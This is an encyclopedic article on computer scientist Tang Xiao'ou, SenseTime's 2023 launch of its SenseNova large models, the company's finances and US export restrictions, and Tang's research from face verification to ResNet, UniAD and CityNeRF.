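# Tang Xiao'ou on ChatGPT, large models and SenseTime's SenseNova in 2023

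## Who Tang Xiao'ou was when ChatGPT arrived

Tang Xiao'ou (汤晓鸥, 1968–2023) was a Chinese computer scientist who worked on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images. He founded the company SenseTime in 2014 and later directed the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public research institute. He was setting research direction at both when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and both would have to respond to it. SenseTime launched its SenseNova models in April 2023, amid a continuing debate over whether China had fallen behind. Tang died a little over a year after ChatGPT's release and left few recorded remarks from that period.

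### Large models and ChatGPT

A language model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple arithmetic, that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. Its predictions are random at first. During training it processes billions of passages, and at each step the training program slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. To write, the finished model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A network with billions of parameters, trained this way on a large share of the public web, can also translate, summarise, answer questions and write code. The usual Chinese term is "large model" (大模型), which also covers networks for images and other data.

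OpenAI had already described such a model, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in 2020, but mostly programmers used it. ChatGPT added further training, which used human raters' preferences to steer the model towards useful replies in conversation, and a free web page where anybody could type a question. The web page probably mattered more. By a widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months, and people who had never thought about language models could see one program doing work that had previously needed a dozen programs.

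OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. This left a very large market without its most obvious supplier, and customers and investors wanted a local version from Chinese technology companies. The search company Baidu showed its Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023. SenseTime followed on 10 April and the e-commerce group Alibaba a day later.

### The Multimedia Laboratory

Tang's background was in images rather than language. He came from Anshan in north-eastern China and studied at the University of Science and Technology of China and the University of Rochester. In 1996 he earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a thesis on classifying textures in images. He joined the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) in 1998 and founded its Multimedia Laboratory in 2001. From 2005 to 2008 he also worked at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing.

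Tang switched his laboratory to deep learning around 2012, a decision that made its name. Until then, computer vision relied largely on measurements that researchers designed by hand, such as the pattern of light and dark around each pixel. Deep learning instead uses a neural network of many layers that learns from examples what to measure. Wang Xiaogang, a former student of Tang's who became SenseTime's chief scientist, recalled in a 2024 tribute published by CUHK that Tang saw the potential in 2012 and told the group to switch. The university counts 14 deep learning papers from the laboratory at the two leading vision conferences between 2011 and 2013, nearly half of the world total. The count starts a year before the switch, so some of the group had presumably begun already.

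Tang was early to deep learning, but he was not the only one. Facebook had a deep network for faces, DeepFace, in early 2014, and Tang's laboratory set out to beat it. Another former student, Xue Tianfan, told CUHK that industry abroad did not recognise the importance of deep learning until 2015, which is too generous to Tang.

### The 2014 face recognition result

The contest used a benchmark (a fixed test for comparing systems) called Labeled Faces in the Wild, or LFW. It holds 13,233 photographs of 5,749 public figures, collected from the web, some with bad lighting or odd angles. For each of 6,000 pairs of photographs, the system must decide whether both show the same person, a task called face verification. Half the pairs match, so guessing scores 50%.

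Researchers had also tested people on these photographs, who were right 99.20% of the time when shown the whole picture and 97.53% when shown only the cropped face. The second score was lower because people couldn't see the hair, neck, clothes or background, so whether a system has beaten humans depends on which score it is compared with.

| Who or what | Accuracy on LFW | Equivalent errors in 6,000 pairs |
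|---|---|---|
| People, cropped faces | 97.53% | 148 |
| GaussianFace (April 2014) | 98.52% | 89 |
| DeepID2 (June 2014) | 99.15% | 51 |
| People, whole photographs | 99.20% | 48 |
| DeepID2+ (December 2014) | 99.47% | 32 |

The first claim came from Lu and Tang (2014), in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*. GaussianFace uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that classifies a new case by its similarity to known ones and attaches an uncertainty to the answer. It is slightly surprising, given Tang's reputation, that the system doesn't use deep learning. Its main trick was to add outside data to LFW's own training pairs. Lu and Tang used 40,000 pairs from each of four other collections, and accuracy rose with every collection they added. One version went from 89.33% with no outside data to 97.79% with all four collections. Combining it with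 a second version gave 98.52%, compared with 97.35% for DeepFace.

GaussianFace beat people who saw cropped faces but lost to people who saw whole photographs. It won by about one percentage point, and the laboratory's next paper lists GaussianFace's score with an uncertainty of ±0.66. Lu and Tang acknowledged that their human subjects were matching strangers and that people are much better with faces they know. They concluded that passing human performance "may only be symbolically significant".

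Two months later, deep learning took over. *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (Sun, Wang and Tang, 2014) presented DeepID2, a system in which neural networks turn patches of a face into lists of 160 numbers. The networks are trained on two tasks, balanced by a weighting factor. The first is to identify the person in a picture from 8,192 candidates, which pushes different people's numbers apart. The second compares pairs of pictures. If both show the same person, the penalty is half the squared distance between the two lists; if they show different people, there is a penalty only when the lists are closer than a set margin. With a single network and a simple distance comparison, adding the second task raised accuracy from 86.43% to 94.95%. The full system selected the 25 most useful patches of each face, repeated the selection six more times on the remaining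 patches, and combined the seven results to reach 99.15%.

Sun and colleagues described this as "on par" with the 99.20% for people who saw whole photographs. It was slightly lower, but the description is fair because DeepID2 was given only the face. The laboratory did not pass 99.20% until December, when *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (2014) reported 99.47% for the successor, DeepID2+.

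Recalling this work, Wang told CUHK that Facebook had samples from 7.5 million people while Tang's team had 200,000 samples. He said that Tang rented hundreds of processors to make up for scarce graphics chips, and that someone else might have given up. The DeepID2 paper describes a training set of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, so the 200,000 samples were most likely photographs rather than people. Counting people on both sides strengthens Wang's point, because it widens the gap from about 37 to one to more than 700 to one. But the 7.5 million figure rests on Wang's memory, since neither of the laboratory's papers from that spring gives the size of Facebook's collection.

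"Better than humans" also calls for caution because checking whether two photographs match is much easier than finding one person in a crowd. *MegaFace* (Miller, Brossard and colleagues, 2015), from the University of Washington, tested leading algorithms against a million faces collected from the photo site Flickr. All the algorithms did very well on LFW, but most got drastically worse as the number of wrong faces to choose from grew, though Google's deep learning system held up better than the human volunteers did. The 2014 result was real, and the laboratory achieved it with little data, but it was a win on a single benchmark where scores were already near the maximum.

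### Founder, executive director, laboratory director

Tang founded SenseTime in October 2014, while the face recognition results were still coming in. Wang told CUHK that Tang had dreamed of turning research into industrial products, and that the breakthrough in face recognition looked like his chance. Tang put in his own money, and at one point the company had only enough cash to last a week. Lin Dahua, another former student and a professor at the university, remembered the company being founded because the technology could not reach its full value inside a university laboratory and somebody had to build products from it.

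SenseTime's *Annual Report 2022* lists Tang as founder and, since 23 August 2021, executive director, responsible for research and innovation strategy and for partnerships with universities. Some accounts call him chairman, but the executive chairman and chief executive was Xu Li, a co-founder, who ran strategy, business development and daily operations. SenseTime's *Proposed Re-election of the Retiring Directors* (2023), a circular to shareholders dated 29 May, still gives the same titles. Caixin's *SenseTime Co-Founder Tang Xiao’ou Dies at 55* (2023) also gives Tang's title as executive director, but calls him a co-founder, a term the company reserved for Xu Li, Wang and others.

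Tang controlled SenseTime through shares that carried ten votes each on most matters. At the end of 2022 he held about a fifth of the stock and 68.28% of the votes, while Xu Li held 3.39% of the votes. SenseTime paid Tang nothing as a director in 2021 or 2022. But speaking for the company was Xu's job, so a SenseTime statement from 2023 is evidence of what Tang thought only if his name is on it.

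Tang's other post was at a public institution, the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled it in July 2020 at the city's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) (He, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). The laboratory describes itself as a "national-level new-type research institute" for original research in basic theory and key technologies. CUHK names Tang as the laboratory's director. SenseTime's annual report instead lists him as head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center since August 2020. Given the date, this is very probably the same job under the institute's formal name. The laboratory and SenseTime were separate bodies that worked together on some models, and Tang had authority in both.

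### SenseTime at the start of 2023

SenseTime, the company Tang controlled, was still mainly a computer vision business. It described itself in its annual report as an AI software company "with a focus on computer vision technologies", and SenseTime (2022) cited the research firm IDC as ranking it first in China's market for vision applications for five years running. It sold software to city authorities, businesses, phone makers and car manufacturers.

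SenseTime had never come close to making a profit. From 2018 to 2022 it lost about 43.8 billion yuan on revenue of about 16.8 billion. Its loss shrank from 17.18 billion yuan in 2021 to 6.09 billion in 2022, but the improvement is misleading. The company's adjusted loss, which leaves out items such as share-based pay, more than tripled, from 1.42 billion to 4.74 billion. Revenue fell by 19% to 3.81 billion yuan in 2022, and sales in the "Smart City" division fell by almost half. Yu (2023), in *SenseTime still struggling as founder passes*, put research spending at 105% of revenue in 2022, up from 45.8% in 2018. SenseTime still had 16.6 billion yuan in cash and similar holdings, enough to cover about three and a half years of losses at the 2022 adjusted rate.

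Large models were both attractive and awkward for SenseTime, whose business was making many specialised networks, one for each customer's problem. It boasted in the annual report that it had put 67,000 models to commercial use by the end of 2022, and that each member of its research staff was producing more than nine a year. If a single large model could do many of those jobs, much of the company's skill in making specialised networks would lose its value, and SenseTime would do better to own the large model than to compete with it. In the same report, SenseTime credited GPT and similar models with "a new wave of explosive growth in AI applications".

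SenseTime was also under US export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a US Commerce Department rule dated 9 October, added 28 organisations to a list of foreign bodies to which American suppliers may not export controlled goods without a licence. WorldECR (2019), a trade publication on export controls, named SenseTime among them, alongside the camera maker Hikvision and the public security bureau of Xinjiang, in western China. The US government alleged that the 28 had taken part in surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities there. MIT, where both Tang and Wang had earned their doctorates, put a joint project with SenseTime under review.

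On 10 December 2021, the US Treasury imposed a second measure, barring American investors from buying into SenseTime, which it described as part of China's "military-industrial complex". SenseTime had been due to price its shares for sale in Hong Kong that day. It postponed the sale and listed on 30 December. The Standard (2023), carrying an Agence France-Presse report of Tang's death, wrongly attached the phrase "military-industrial complex" to the 2019 measure.

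SenseTime denied the allegations and said it had "been caught in the middle of geopolitical disputes". But in 2017 it had set up a "smart policing" company with Leon, a large supplier of surveillance technology in Xinjiang, and it sold its stake only in April 2019, six months before the first listing. The joint venture makes the company's reply look incomplete, though it does not prove what the US government alleged. In the contest that began with ChatGPT, the 2019 listing affected SenseTime's supply of graphics processors. Training a large model takes thousands of them, the best were American designs, and SenseTime had been on the restricted list for more than three years.

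## SenseTime's case for SenseNova, April 2023

SenseTime based its case for SenseNova on the thousands of graphics processors it already owned. In the launch press release, SenseTime (2023) gave its formula for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle almost any mental task, as "foundation models + large-scale computing". Xu Li, the chief executive, expected demand for computing power to surge because the number of parameters would grow exponentially, and the volume of data would grow massively as models took in pictures and sound as well as text. The company said useful infrastructure was scarce, and it had spent five years building some.

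Wang Xiaogang, SenseTime's chief scientist, explained why one large model should beat many small ones, even though the company had made tens of thousands of specialised models. In Xinmin Evening News' *商汤推出“日日新”大模型* (2023), the fullest account of the launch, he compared a large model to a gifted athlete who needs only a few pointers from a coach to learn a new move. A specialised model needs patient teaching, with large amounts of data that people label or a large model generates.

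Wang also cited emergence, the sudden appearance of new abilities once a model passes a certain size. Emergence is a much stronger reason to build bigger models than to expect that building them will lead to AGI. Neither Xu nor Wang defined AGI or gave a date for it in the release.

### The launch

SenseTime presented the models on 10 April 2023 at its computing centre in Lingang, a free-trade zone in Shanghai. Xu led the live demonstrations and called the event the opening of a supermarket for large models. The chatbot, SenseChat, began with easy tasks. It wrote an advertising slogan for itself. Over several rounds of questions, it also told a story about a cat catching fish, according to *Alibaba-backed SenseTime unfurls China’s latest ChatGPT rival*, a Bloomberg report in The Star.

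Then a programmer loaded a PDF of China's patent law and asked whether the rules on application periods had changed that year. According to Xinmin Evening News, SenseChat paused and replied that an applicant could get a patent within two years at the fastest. The reported reply did not answer whether the rules had changed.

The medical demonstration went better. A user typed that overtime had been exhausting and that their eyes had turned yellow. SenseChat first asked about other symptoms. When the user replied that their palms had also been yellowish for more than a month, it said they might have jaundice and recommended a liver function test soon. Xu said SenseTime was already working with two Shanghai hospitals, on patient follow-up at one and online consultations at the other.

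SenseChat also wrote computer code from plain requests in English or Chinese. SenseTime said that in its internal tests the assistant raised coding efficiency by 62% and solved, at the first attempt, 40.2% (about 66) of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, a public benchmark. The company said this score beat the one Microsoft had published for its Copilot assistant, but a month earlier OpenAI had reported higher scores of 67% for GPT-4 and 48.1% for the older GPT-3.5.

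The image generator, SenseMirage, drew the loudest applause. Its first attempt at a young woman in the style of 1980s Hong Kong was mediocre. The presenters gave it several pictures in that style to learn from, and a little later it produced a much better image. This illustrated Wang's comparison with an athlete and was probably the best evidence for the company's argument that day.

| Product | Function | Size stated in April 2023 |
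|---|---|---|
| SenseChat (商量) | Conversation, long documents, code | Over 100 billion parameters |
| SenseMirage (秒画) | Images from text, at up to 6K resolution | 1 billion |
| SenseAvatar (如影) | A digital double of a person, from a five-minute video | No figure |
| SenseSpace (琼宇) | 3D models of large places | No figure |
| SenseThings (格物) | 3D models of single objects | No figure |
| Vision model | Recognising what is in an image, for example for cars | 32 billion |

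The three sizes come from TechNode, which cited Wang for SenseChat's. Xu gave a more exact figure for SenseChat of 180 billion parameters. The "hundreds of billions" in SenseTime's English release looks like a loose translation of a Chinese phrase that means "on the order of 100 billion". TechNode compared SenseChat with ChatGPT, which it listed at 175 billion, but that is the published size of GPT-3, and OpenAI had not published one for ChatGPT. The HumanEval scores suggest that a model with more parameters is not necessarily better.

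The launch reports quote Xu, Wang and Chen Yuheng, a co-founder who helped run the SenseCore business, but not Tang. The Star mentions Tang only as background, as a co-founder who briefly became one of the world's richest people when the company went public. He may well have approved the plan, since he controlled the votes and was responsible for research strategy, but the arguments on record are Xu's and Wang's.

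### The name

SenseNova's Chinese name, 日日新, means "new every day". It comes from a line in the *Great Learning*, a chapter of the Confucian classic the *Book of Rites*: 苟日新，日日新，又日新. The English version in China Youth Daily's *日新* (2025) means roughly that anyone who can improve today should do so every day and then go further. According to the chapter, the line was inscribed on the bathtub of Tang, the king who founded the Shang dynasty.

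That king is known in Chinese as Shang Tang (商汤), which is also SenseTime's Chinese name, so the company named its models after its namesake's motto. The chatbot's name, 商量, means "to talk something over" and begins with the same character, 商. Tang Xiao'ou's surname is the king's 汤, though Xu did not mention this when he explained the name. In the Chinese release, SenseTime (2023) quoted Xu as hoping that the models would iterate faster and solve problems better every day.

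### SenseCore and its numbers

SenseTime trained SenseNova on its computing system, SenseCore (大装置), and runs it there for customers. The company said the system had 27,000 graphics processors (GPUs) with a combined output of 5,000 petaflops. A petaflop is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, so this is about 185 trillion per chip. In a stockbroker's note, *商汤发布日日新大模型，助力企业提升 AI应用与创新能力*, Zhu (2023) described the chips as mainly Nvidia A100s. Nvidia rates an A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 27,000 of them would produce about 8,400 petaflops. Either many of SenseTime's chips were weaker or the company counted differently.

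Another broker's note, *商汤发布“日日新 SenseNova”大模型，表现超预期* (Xie and Yao, 2023), repeated SenseTime's claim that SenseCore could train up to 20 models of 100 billion parameters at once. The arithmetic supports this. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, which one twentieth of SenseCore, running at 40% of its rated speed, would complete in about 36 days.

So SenseTime very probably had enough computing power to train a model of GPT-3's class, as few other Chinese companies did. But the totals do not show how much of SenseCore was available for SenseNova. SenseTime was already selling services on it to more than eight large customers, including banks, game companies and research institutes. The totals also do not show how much of the time the chips were busy, or how fast the connections between them were, which limits how many chips can work together on one model.

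Expanding its computing capacity was a bigger worry for SenseTime. The Star questioned whether Chinese companies could keep getting high-end chips, because in 2022 the US government had restricted sales of AI processors, including the A100, to all Chinese customers. If Xu was right that demand for computing would surge, SenseTime's 27,000 GPUs would not be enough for long.

### Business customers first

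Xu expected chatbots in China to "initially develop fast" among business customers, with consumer services to follow. He told Cao and Ren, in *Chinese AI firm SenseTime launches ChatGPT rival SenseNova*, that SenseTime had to improve its technology and fine-tune its services before it could make money from AI. He named online shops and video-game developers as likely clients. SenseTime also had commercial reasons to start with businesses, since it had always sold mainly to organisations and had no search engine or shopping app through which to reach the public.

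SenseTime offered these customers what it called Model-as-a-Service. They could use SenseNova over the internet, have it label their data, or train their own version of a model on SenseCore. The company said automatic labelling was nearly a hundred times as efficient as labelling by hand, and that its software could more than double the efficiency of running a large model. It had used the vision model in its own car business to build a perception system that recognises 3,000 types of object.

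Programmers were another intended market. The Star reported Xu as saying that people did about 80% of the work in AI development and that AI would eventually do 80%, leaving people the 20% that involves directing and polishing. Xinmin Evening News reported a narrower claim, that AI will generate 80% of code. Writing code is only part of a programmer's job, so a team could hand over most of its code and still spend its days deciding what to build and checking the result. SenseTime's own test fell well short of either version, since a programmer who works 62% more efficiently finishes the same task in about 38% less time. Xu gave no date for the reversal, so his claim is best read as a forecast about later models.

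### No public access, few outside tests

Hardly anybody could check SenseTime's claims in April. The company opened SenseNova only to government and corporate clients, which TechNode contrasted with the approach of Baidu and Alibaba. Xu's business-first plan explains the closed testing. The demonstrations took place on SenseTime's premises with prompts it had presumably prepared, and the coding figures came from its own tests.

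The rules for generative AI were also unsettled. China's internet regulator published draft measures on 11 April, the day after the launch. A chatbot open to everyone could easily have broken the final rules, so caution made sense.

SenseTime announced the first big upgrade to SenseNova on 7 July 2023 at WAIC, where Xu again presented the products. SenseTime (2023) said that SenseChat 2.0 could take longer inputs and came in several sizes, including versions small enough for phones. SenseMirage grew from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters in three months. SenseAvatar gained 4K video and the ability to sing. SenseSpace could map 100 square kilometres in 38 hours, and the company added a Chinese medical model called Dayi (大医). These were improvements on paper, but almost all the figures describe size, speed or resolution, and few help a customer judge whether the answers are right.

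### How SenseTime said it managed the risks

SenseTime described its safeguards in *日日新，思无邪* (2023), a white paper on AI ethics that it first issued that July. The second half of the title, "thoughts without evil", is how Confucius summed up the *Book of Songs*. The white paper represents the company's view, not Tang's. Hu Zhengkun and Tian Feng of SenseTime wrote it, and Xu sat on the editorial board, but Tang did not.

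Hu and Tian saw a new kind of risk in the switch to large models. When a company builds a separate model for each job, a fault stays in one product, whereas a fault in a foundation model spreads to everything built on it. They described safeguards at three points:

- Before training, staff review where data comes from and whether SenseTime may use it, then remove text or images that are faulty, sensitive or deliberately poisoned (planted to make the model misbehave).
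- Before release, testers score the model's answers and try to break it. They reword questions to see if SenseChat stays consistent, and use leading prompts to try to draw out private information or politically and ethically sensitive replies.
- In use, software and human reviewers screen what goes in and what comes out. SenseTime labels generated content visibly and also adds a hidden watermark, so that it can trace a picture or video to its source.

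These are sensible measures, and SenseTime fed the test results back into training. But the safety tests it listed for SenseChat covered only political and ethical sensitivity, although Hu and Tian had named online fraud and cyberattacks among the dangers a few pages earlier. They also wrote that SenseNova handled risks rather well compared with the world's main comparable models, but that SenseTime would share the results only with selected parties, for security reasons. Security can be a good reason to keep the details of successful attacks private, but it hardly applies to overall scores, and the comparison is worth little without them.

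SenseTime ends the white paper by responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. In the letter, published in March 2023, the institute warned of an out-of-control race between AI laboratories and called for a pause on giant experiments. SenseTime argued that governments and companies should avoid a runaway race in regulation as well as in technology. It asked for clear rules on risks already observed, such as leaks of private data, and for international coordination.

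SenseNova was still in invitation-only testing at that point. SenseTime opened SenseChat to the public on 31 August 2023, after the government cleared a first group of Chinese chatbots.

### Later versions

SenseTime kept releasing new versions quickly, usually claiming to match the best American model of the time. SenseTime (2024) described the language model in SenseNova 4.0, from February 2024, as "neck-and-neck with GPT-4". Version 5.0 followed in April, and China Daily's *SenseTime unveils latest large model SenseNova 5.0, full-stack large model matrix* reported that it ranked first on MMBench, a test of understanding images and text together. MMBench was not entirely neutral, because researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Tang had directed, had helped to create it.

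SuperCLUE, which tests Chinese models, offers better evidence because it is an outside group. Xinmin Evening News (2025) reported that SenseNova-5o, a model for live voice and video conversation, came first in China in SuperCLUE's new test of that skill in January 2025, with 68.59 points. The newspaper added that SenseTime's news had attracted limited attention. On 8 February, SenseTime began offering customers models from DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, on SenseCore. This fitted the 2023 plan because SenseTime could earn money from its computing power whichever model a customer preferred.

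According to SenseTime, SenseNova V6.5 Pro scored 75.35 in December 2025 on SuperCLUE's test of models that combine vision and language, again ranking first among Chinese models. Both wins involved work with sound or images, where the company's background helps most.

Since then SenseTime has moved towards open models and office work. In April 2026 it released SenseNova U1, which interprets and generates images, for anyone to download. TechNode's *SenseTime open-sources 9-billion-parameter AI model that reuses layers for deeper processing* (2026) covered an experimental model that passes data through the same layers repeatedly, adding processing steps without adding parameters. Its 9 billion parameters are a twentieth of the number Xu gave for SenseChat in 2023. SenseTime released the latest main version, SenseNova 6.8 Flash, which makes presentations, posters and websites, on 2 November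 2026 (TechNode, *SenseTime launches SenseNova 6.8 Flash for office and design workflows*, 2026).

### What it did for the business

Generative AI brought in 20.3% of SenseTime's revenue in the first half of 2023, double its share a year earlier. Yu pointed out that the growth started from a low base. SenseNova was on the market for less than three of those six months, so it cannot account for all of that revenue.

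By the first half of 2026, generative AI made up 79.9% of SenseTime's total revenue of 2.91 billion yuan. The category includes computing services as well as models. SenseCore had grown to 48,000 petaflops, nearly ten times the 2023 figure, and SenseTime (2026) said that four outside developers of foundation models were using it. Measured by revenue, Xu's bet succeeded, because SenseTime had gone from a computer vision company to mostly a generative AI company in three years.

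SenseTime reported a profit of 617 million yuan for that half-year, its first since listing, but TMTPost's *商汤的6亿利润，从哪来？* traced it largely to gains on investments and the sale of subsidiaries. The adjusted result was still a loss of 386 million yuan. Growth in generative AI revenue had slowed to 28.2%, from 72.7% a year before, while depreciation and running costs at the computing centres had roughly tripled to 529 million yuan.

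Unpaid bills from the old business also still weakened SenseTime's accounts. Caixin's *商汤上半年营收扭亏 三年以上应收账款占比近五成* (2026) found that 46.3% of the money customers owed SenseTime was more than three years overdue or outstanding, so those bills date from the first months of SenseNova or earlier. TMTPost concluded that SenseTime had not published enough to show whether its generative AI business makes money after covering its own computing costs.

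## What Tang himself said in 2023

Searches turned up only one public statement by Tang from 2023, a speech titled "Hello, Shanghai" (你好，上海) that he gave on 6 July at the opening ceremony of WAIC in Shanghai. They did not turn up a full transcript.

Most of what survives of Tang's remarks comes from two accounts. 环球网's *世界人工智能大会(WAIC 2023)开幕 合力打造全球顶尖人工智能盛会* (2023), on the Global Times newspaper's website, covers the research Tang presented and how he ended. 郜 (2023), a column by Gao Yang in the next day's Xinmin Evening News, covers what Tang said about his students.

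| Part of the speech | Form in which it survives | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The stories of three former students | Paraphrase | 郜 |
| A new generation of students has made a successful start in Shanghai | One quoted sentence | 郜 |
| A prize-winning paper on autonomous driving, and the 3D city model CityNeRF | Summary | 环球网 |
| A closing line borrowed from a film | Quotation | 环球网, CUHK |

Other speakers at the ceremony discussed ChatGPT and its rivals. Shanghai Municipal Information Office's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023) reports the computer scientist Yao Qizhi's prediction that such tools would move from office work into robots, but it reports nothing Tang said. Yicai Global (2023) confirmed that Tang gave a keynote but reported none of its content.

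In the surviving accounts, large models come up only in Tang's remark about one student and in the description of CityNeRF as a 3D large model. Searches found no remark by him on ChatGPT or on China's position in AI, and none of these accounts quotes him on AI risk. We can't infer his opinions from this, because the reporters were summarising a crowded ceremony, with Elon Musk on the programme, and could easily have left things out. Gao's column includes the line "China will not fall behind", but he attributes it to Shanghai's young people.

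### Three students and a tree

Tang compared the recent history of AI to the growth of a tree. In Gao's paraphrase, Wang Xiaogang scattered many original seeds in the first years of deep learning, He Kaiming made its roots firm and very deep, and Lin Dahua gave it thick branches and leaves.

The seeds Wang referred to were the early deep learning papers from Tang's laboratory, including its 2014 face recognition work. CPII, a Hong Kong research centre set up by SenseTime and CUHK, still lists the 99.15% score among Tang's main achievements in its tribute, *In Honor of the Life and Legacy of Professor Xiaoou Tang (1968-2023)* (2023).

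The group had tried deep networks on several other problems before that. In 2013 Wang, Tang and their student Sun Yi used them to find the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth in a photograph. The first networks processed large parts of the face to estimate each position roughly, and later ones used small patches around those estimates to correct them. The same year, Wang and Ouyang Wanli built a pedestrian detector that learned to recognise body parts and allow for hidden ones within a single network. The basic kind of network was decades old by then, so the originality lay mostly in making it work on new problems.

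He Kaiming did his doctorate under Tang. In 2009 the two of them and Sun Jian of Microsoft won the best paper award at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, for a method of removing haze from a single photograph. In a clear outdoor picture, almost every small patch outside the sky contains a pixel that is nearly black in at least one of red, green or blue. Haze adds pale light everywhere, so the darkest value in each patch shows roughly how much haze to subtract. Lin told CUHK that Tang thought the core of any truly good work could be explained in two sentences, which is nearly true of this paper.

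The "deep roots" almost certainly refer to the residual network, or ResNet, which He and three colleagues published in 2015. By then He had left Tang's laboratory and was at Microsoft in Beijing, so Tang was claiming He as a student, not ResNet as his laboratory's work.

ResNet solved a problem that made very deep networks do worse than shallower ones, even on the pictures they had trained on. The deeper networks should have been able to do at least as well, since their extra layers could simply pass their input along unchanged. Their poor results on the training pictures showed that training was failing to find this solution, not that the networks had memorised their examples.

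He's team added shortcuts. In a plain network, a block of layers receives an input *x* and has to produce the whole of the desired output, *H(x)*. In a residual network, the shortcut carries *x* around the block and adds it back at the end, so that

output = *x* + *F(x)*

and the block has to learn only the difference, *F(x)* = *H(x)* − *x*. If the best thing a block can do is nothing, training only has to push *F(x)* towards zero, which is much easier than learning to copy an input through several layers of arithmetic.

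The effect was clear on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised a plain network's error from 27.94% to 28.54%. With shortcuts, the same change cut the error from 27.88% to 25.03%. The team then trained a 152-layer network and won the 2015 ImageNet competition. The 2014 winner had used 22 layers.

Shortcuts also help the training signal, which travels backwards from the output. In a plain network, each layer multiplies the signal by some factor. If that factor is 0.9, only about one part in 38,000 survives 100 layers. A shortcut lets part of the signal bypass each block and arrive at full strength. He's team doubted that fading signals explained the failure of their own plain networks, which already had another remedy for fading. But the direct route proved useful when they trained a network of 1,001 layers the following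 year.

This work matters for large models too. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with shortcuts of this kind, and ChatGPT descends from it.

In Gao's column, Tang credits Lin with "development" (开发) and large models. Tang may well have said "open source" (开源), which differs by one character and means code that anyone may use and change. That would fit Lin's career much better. According to CUHK, Lin leads OpenMMLab, a project that builds open-source toolboxes for computer vision research.

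The best-known toolbox, MMDetection, finds objects in pictures. It splits a detector into standard parts, typically a network that extracts features from the image (often a ResNet), a section that combines features at different scales, and a final section that draws boxes and names the objects. A researcher can change one part to test a new idea and leave the rest alone. Before such toolboxes, published methods often came with incompatible code, so it was hard to tell whether a better score came from a better idea or from more careful training. By 2023, Lin was a leading scientist at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which developed the Intern family of large models.

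The tree story can be read as an argument that progress in AI depends on original research and the people trained to do it, and that large models are a recent result of that older work. Tang does not draw this conclusion in any surviving line of the speech.

This reading does fit other things he said. SenseTime has collected press tributes to him. In one, the magazine China Entrepreneur recalled him saying that the core competitive strength in AI is its reserve of talent. In another, National Business Daily quoted him telling SenseTime's 2022 annual meeting that all the company's efforts were for the next generation. The first remark is undated and the second is from before 2023, so they support the reading but don't add to the record of what he said that year.

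Tang's story is a very incomplete history. The surviving version leaves out the University of Toronto group whose 2012 ImageNet victory started the rush into deep learning, and the Google researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. It also leaves out computing power, which Xu Li had made central to SenseTime's case for SenseNova three months earlier. But Tang was a teacher praising his students, so it would be a mistake to treat this omission as disagreement with Xu.

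### The driving paper

The first result Tang presented was *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, which had won a best paper award at CVPR two weeks earlier. A self-driving car has to detect the objects around it, track them, map the lanes, predict where other road users will go and plan its own path. Engineers have usually built a separate module for each task and trained it to do well on its own test. Errors then accumulate from one module to the next, and a detector's test may count a distant parked car as much as a child stepping off the kerb.

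The paper's system, UniAD, joins these jobs in one network and organises them around the final plan. It combines images from several cameras into a view of the road from above. It then represents each road user as a list of numbers and passes this from tracking to prediction to planning, so the later stages receive more than a labelled box. Because the parts are connected, training can adjust the earlier ones according to how good the final plan was.

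The team tested UniAD on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. Its planned path for the next three seconds was on average 1.03 metres from the human driver's, compared with 2.11 metres for ST-P3, an earlier camera-based system. The share of plans that would have led to a collision was 0.31%, down from 0.71% for ST-P3.

These are large improvements on a weak test. The drives are recordings, so the system's decisions never affect what happens next. In May 2023, before the award, Zhai Jiangtian and colleagues at Baidu showed that a very simple network could match the human driver's path about as well on nuScenes without seeing the road, using only the car's recent movements and a basic instruction such as "turn left". The prize was reasonable recognition of UniAD's good design for connecting the parts of a driving system, but the nuScenes scores are poor evidence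 that it could drive a car safely.

Reports differ on what the award was a first for. According to 环球网, the winning paper was the first with all-Chinese authors to take top honours at any of the three leading computer vision conferences. If "top honours" means a best paper award, that is wrong, because He, Sun and Tang, all Chinese, won it at CVPR in 2009, and the four Chinese researchers behind ResNet won it there in 2016. Tang is unlikely to have made the claim in that form, since he shared the 2009 award.

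Xinmin Evening News, on the same page as 郜, reported more narrowly that this was the first best paper in nearly ten years with a Chinese academic institution as the lead affiliation. This narrower claim is probably the right one. It is compatible with both earlier prizes, because one was 14 years old and the other went to researchers at an American company.

环球网 also called the winners Tang's team. He directed the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which led the work with people from Wuhan University and SenseTime, but he was not among the paper's 16 authors.

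### CityNeRF

CityNeRF, the second result, learns a three-dimensional city scene from photographs. It builds on the neural radiance field, or NeRF, which American researchers introduced in 2020. A NeRF is a neural network that stores a scene in its parameters. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it returns a colour and a density, which is high in solid objects and close to zero in empty air.

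To draw one pixel, the program follows a line from the camera into the scene, queries the network about many points along it and adds up their colours. A colour counts for more if its point is dense and for less if something dense is in front of it. During training, the program compares its pixels with those in real photographs and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. It doesn't need a 3D model. If enough photographs overlap, a consistent scene is the easiest way to match them all, and the trained network can then show that scene from positions where no photograph was taken.

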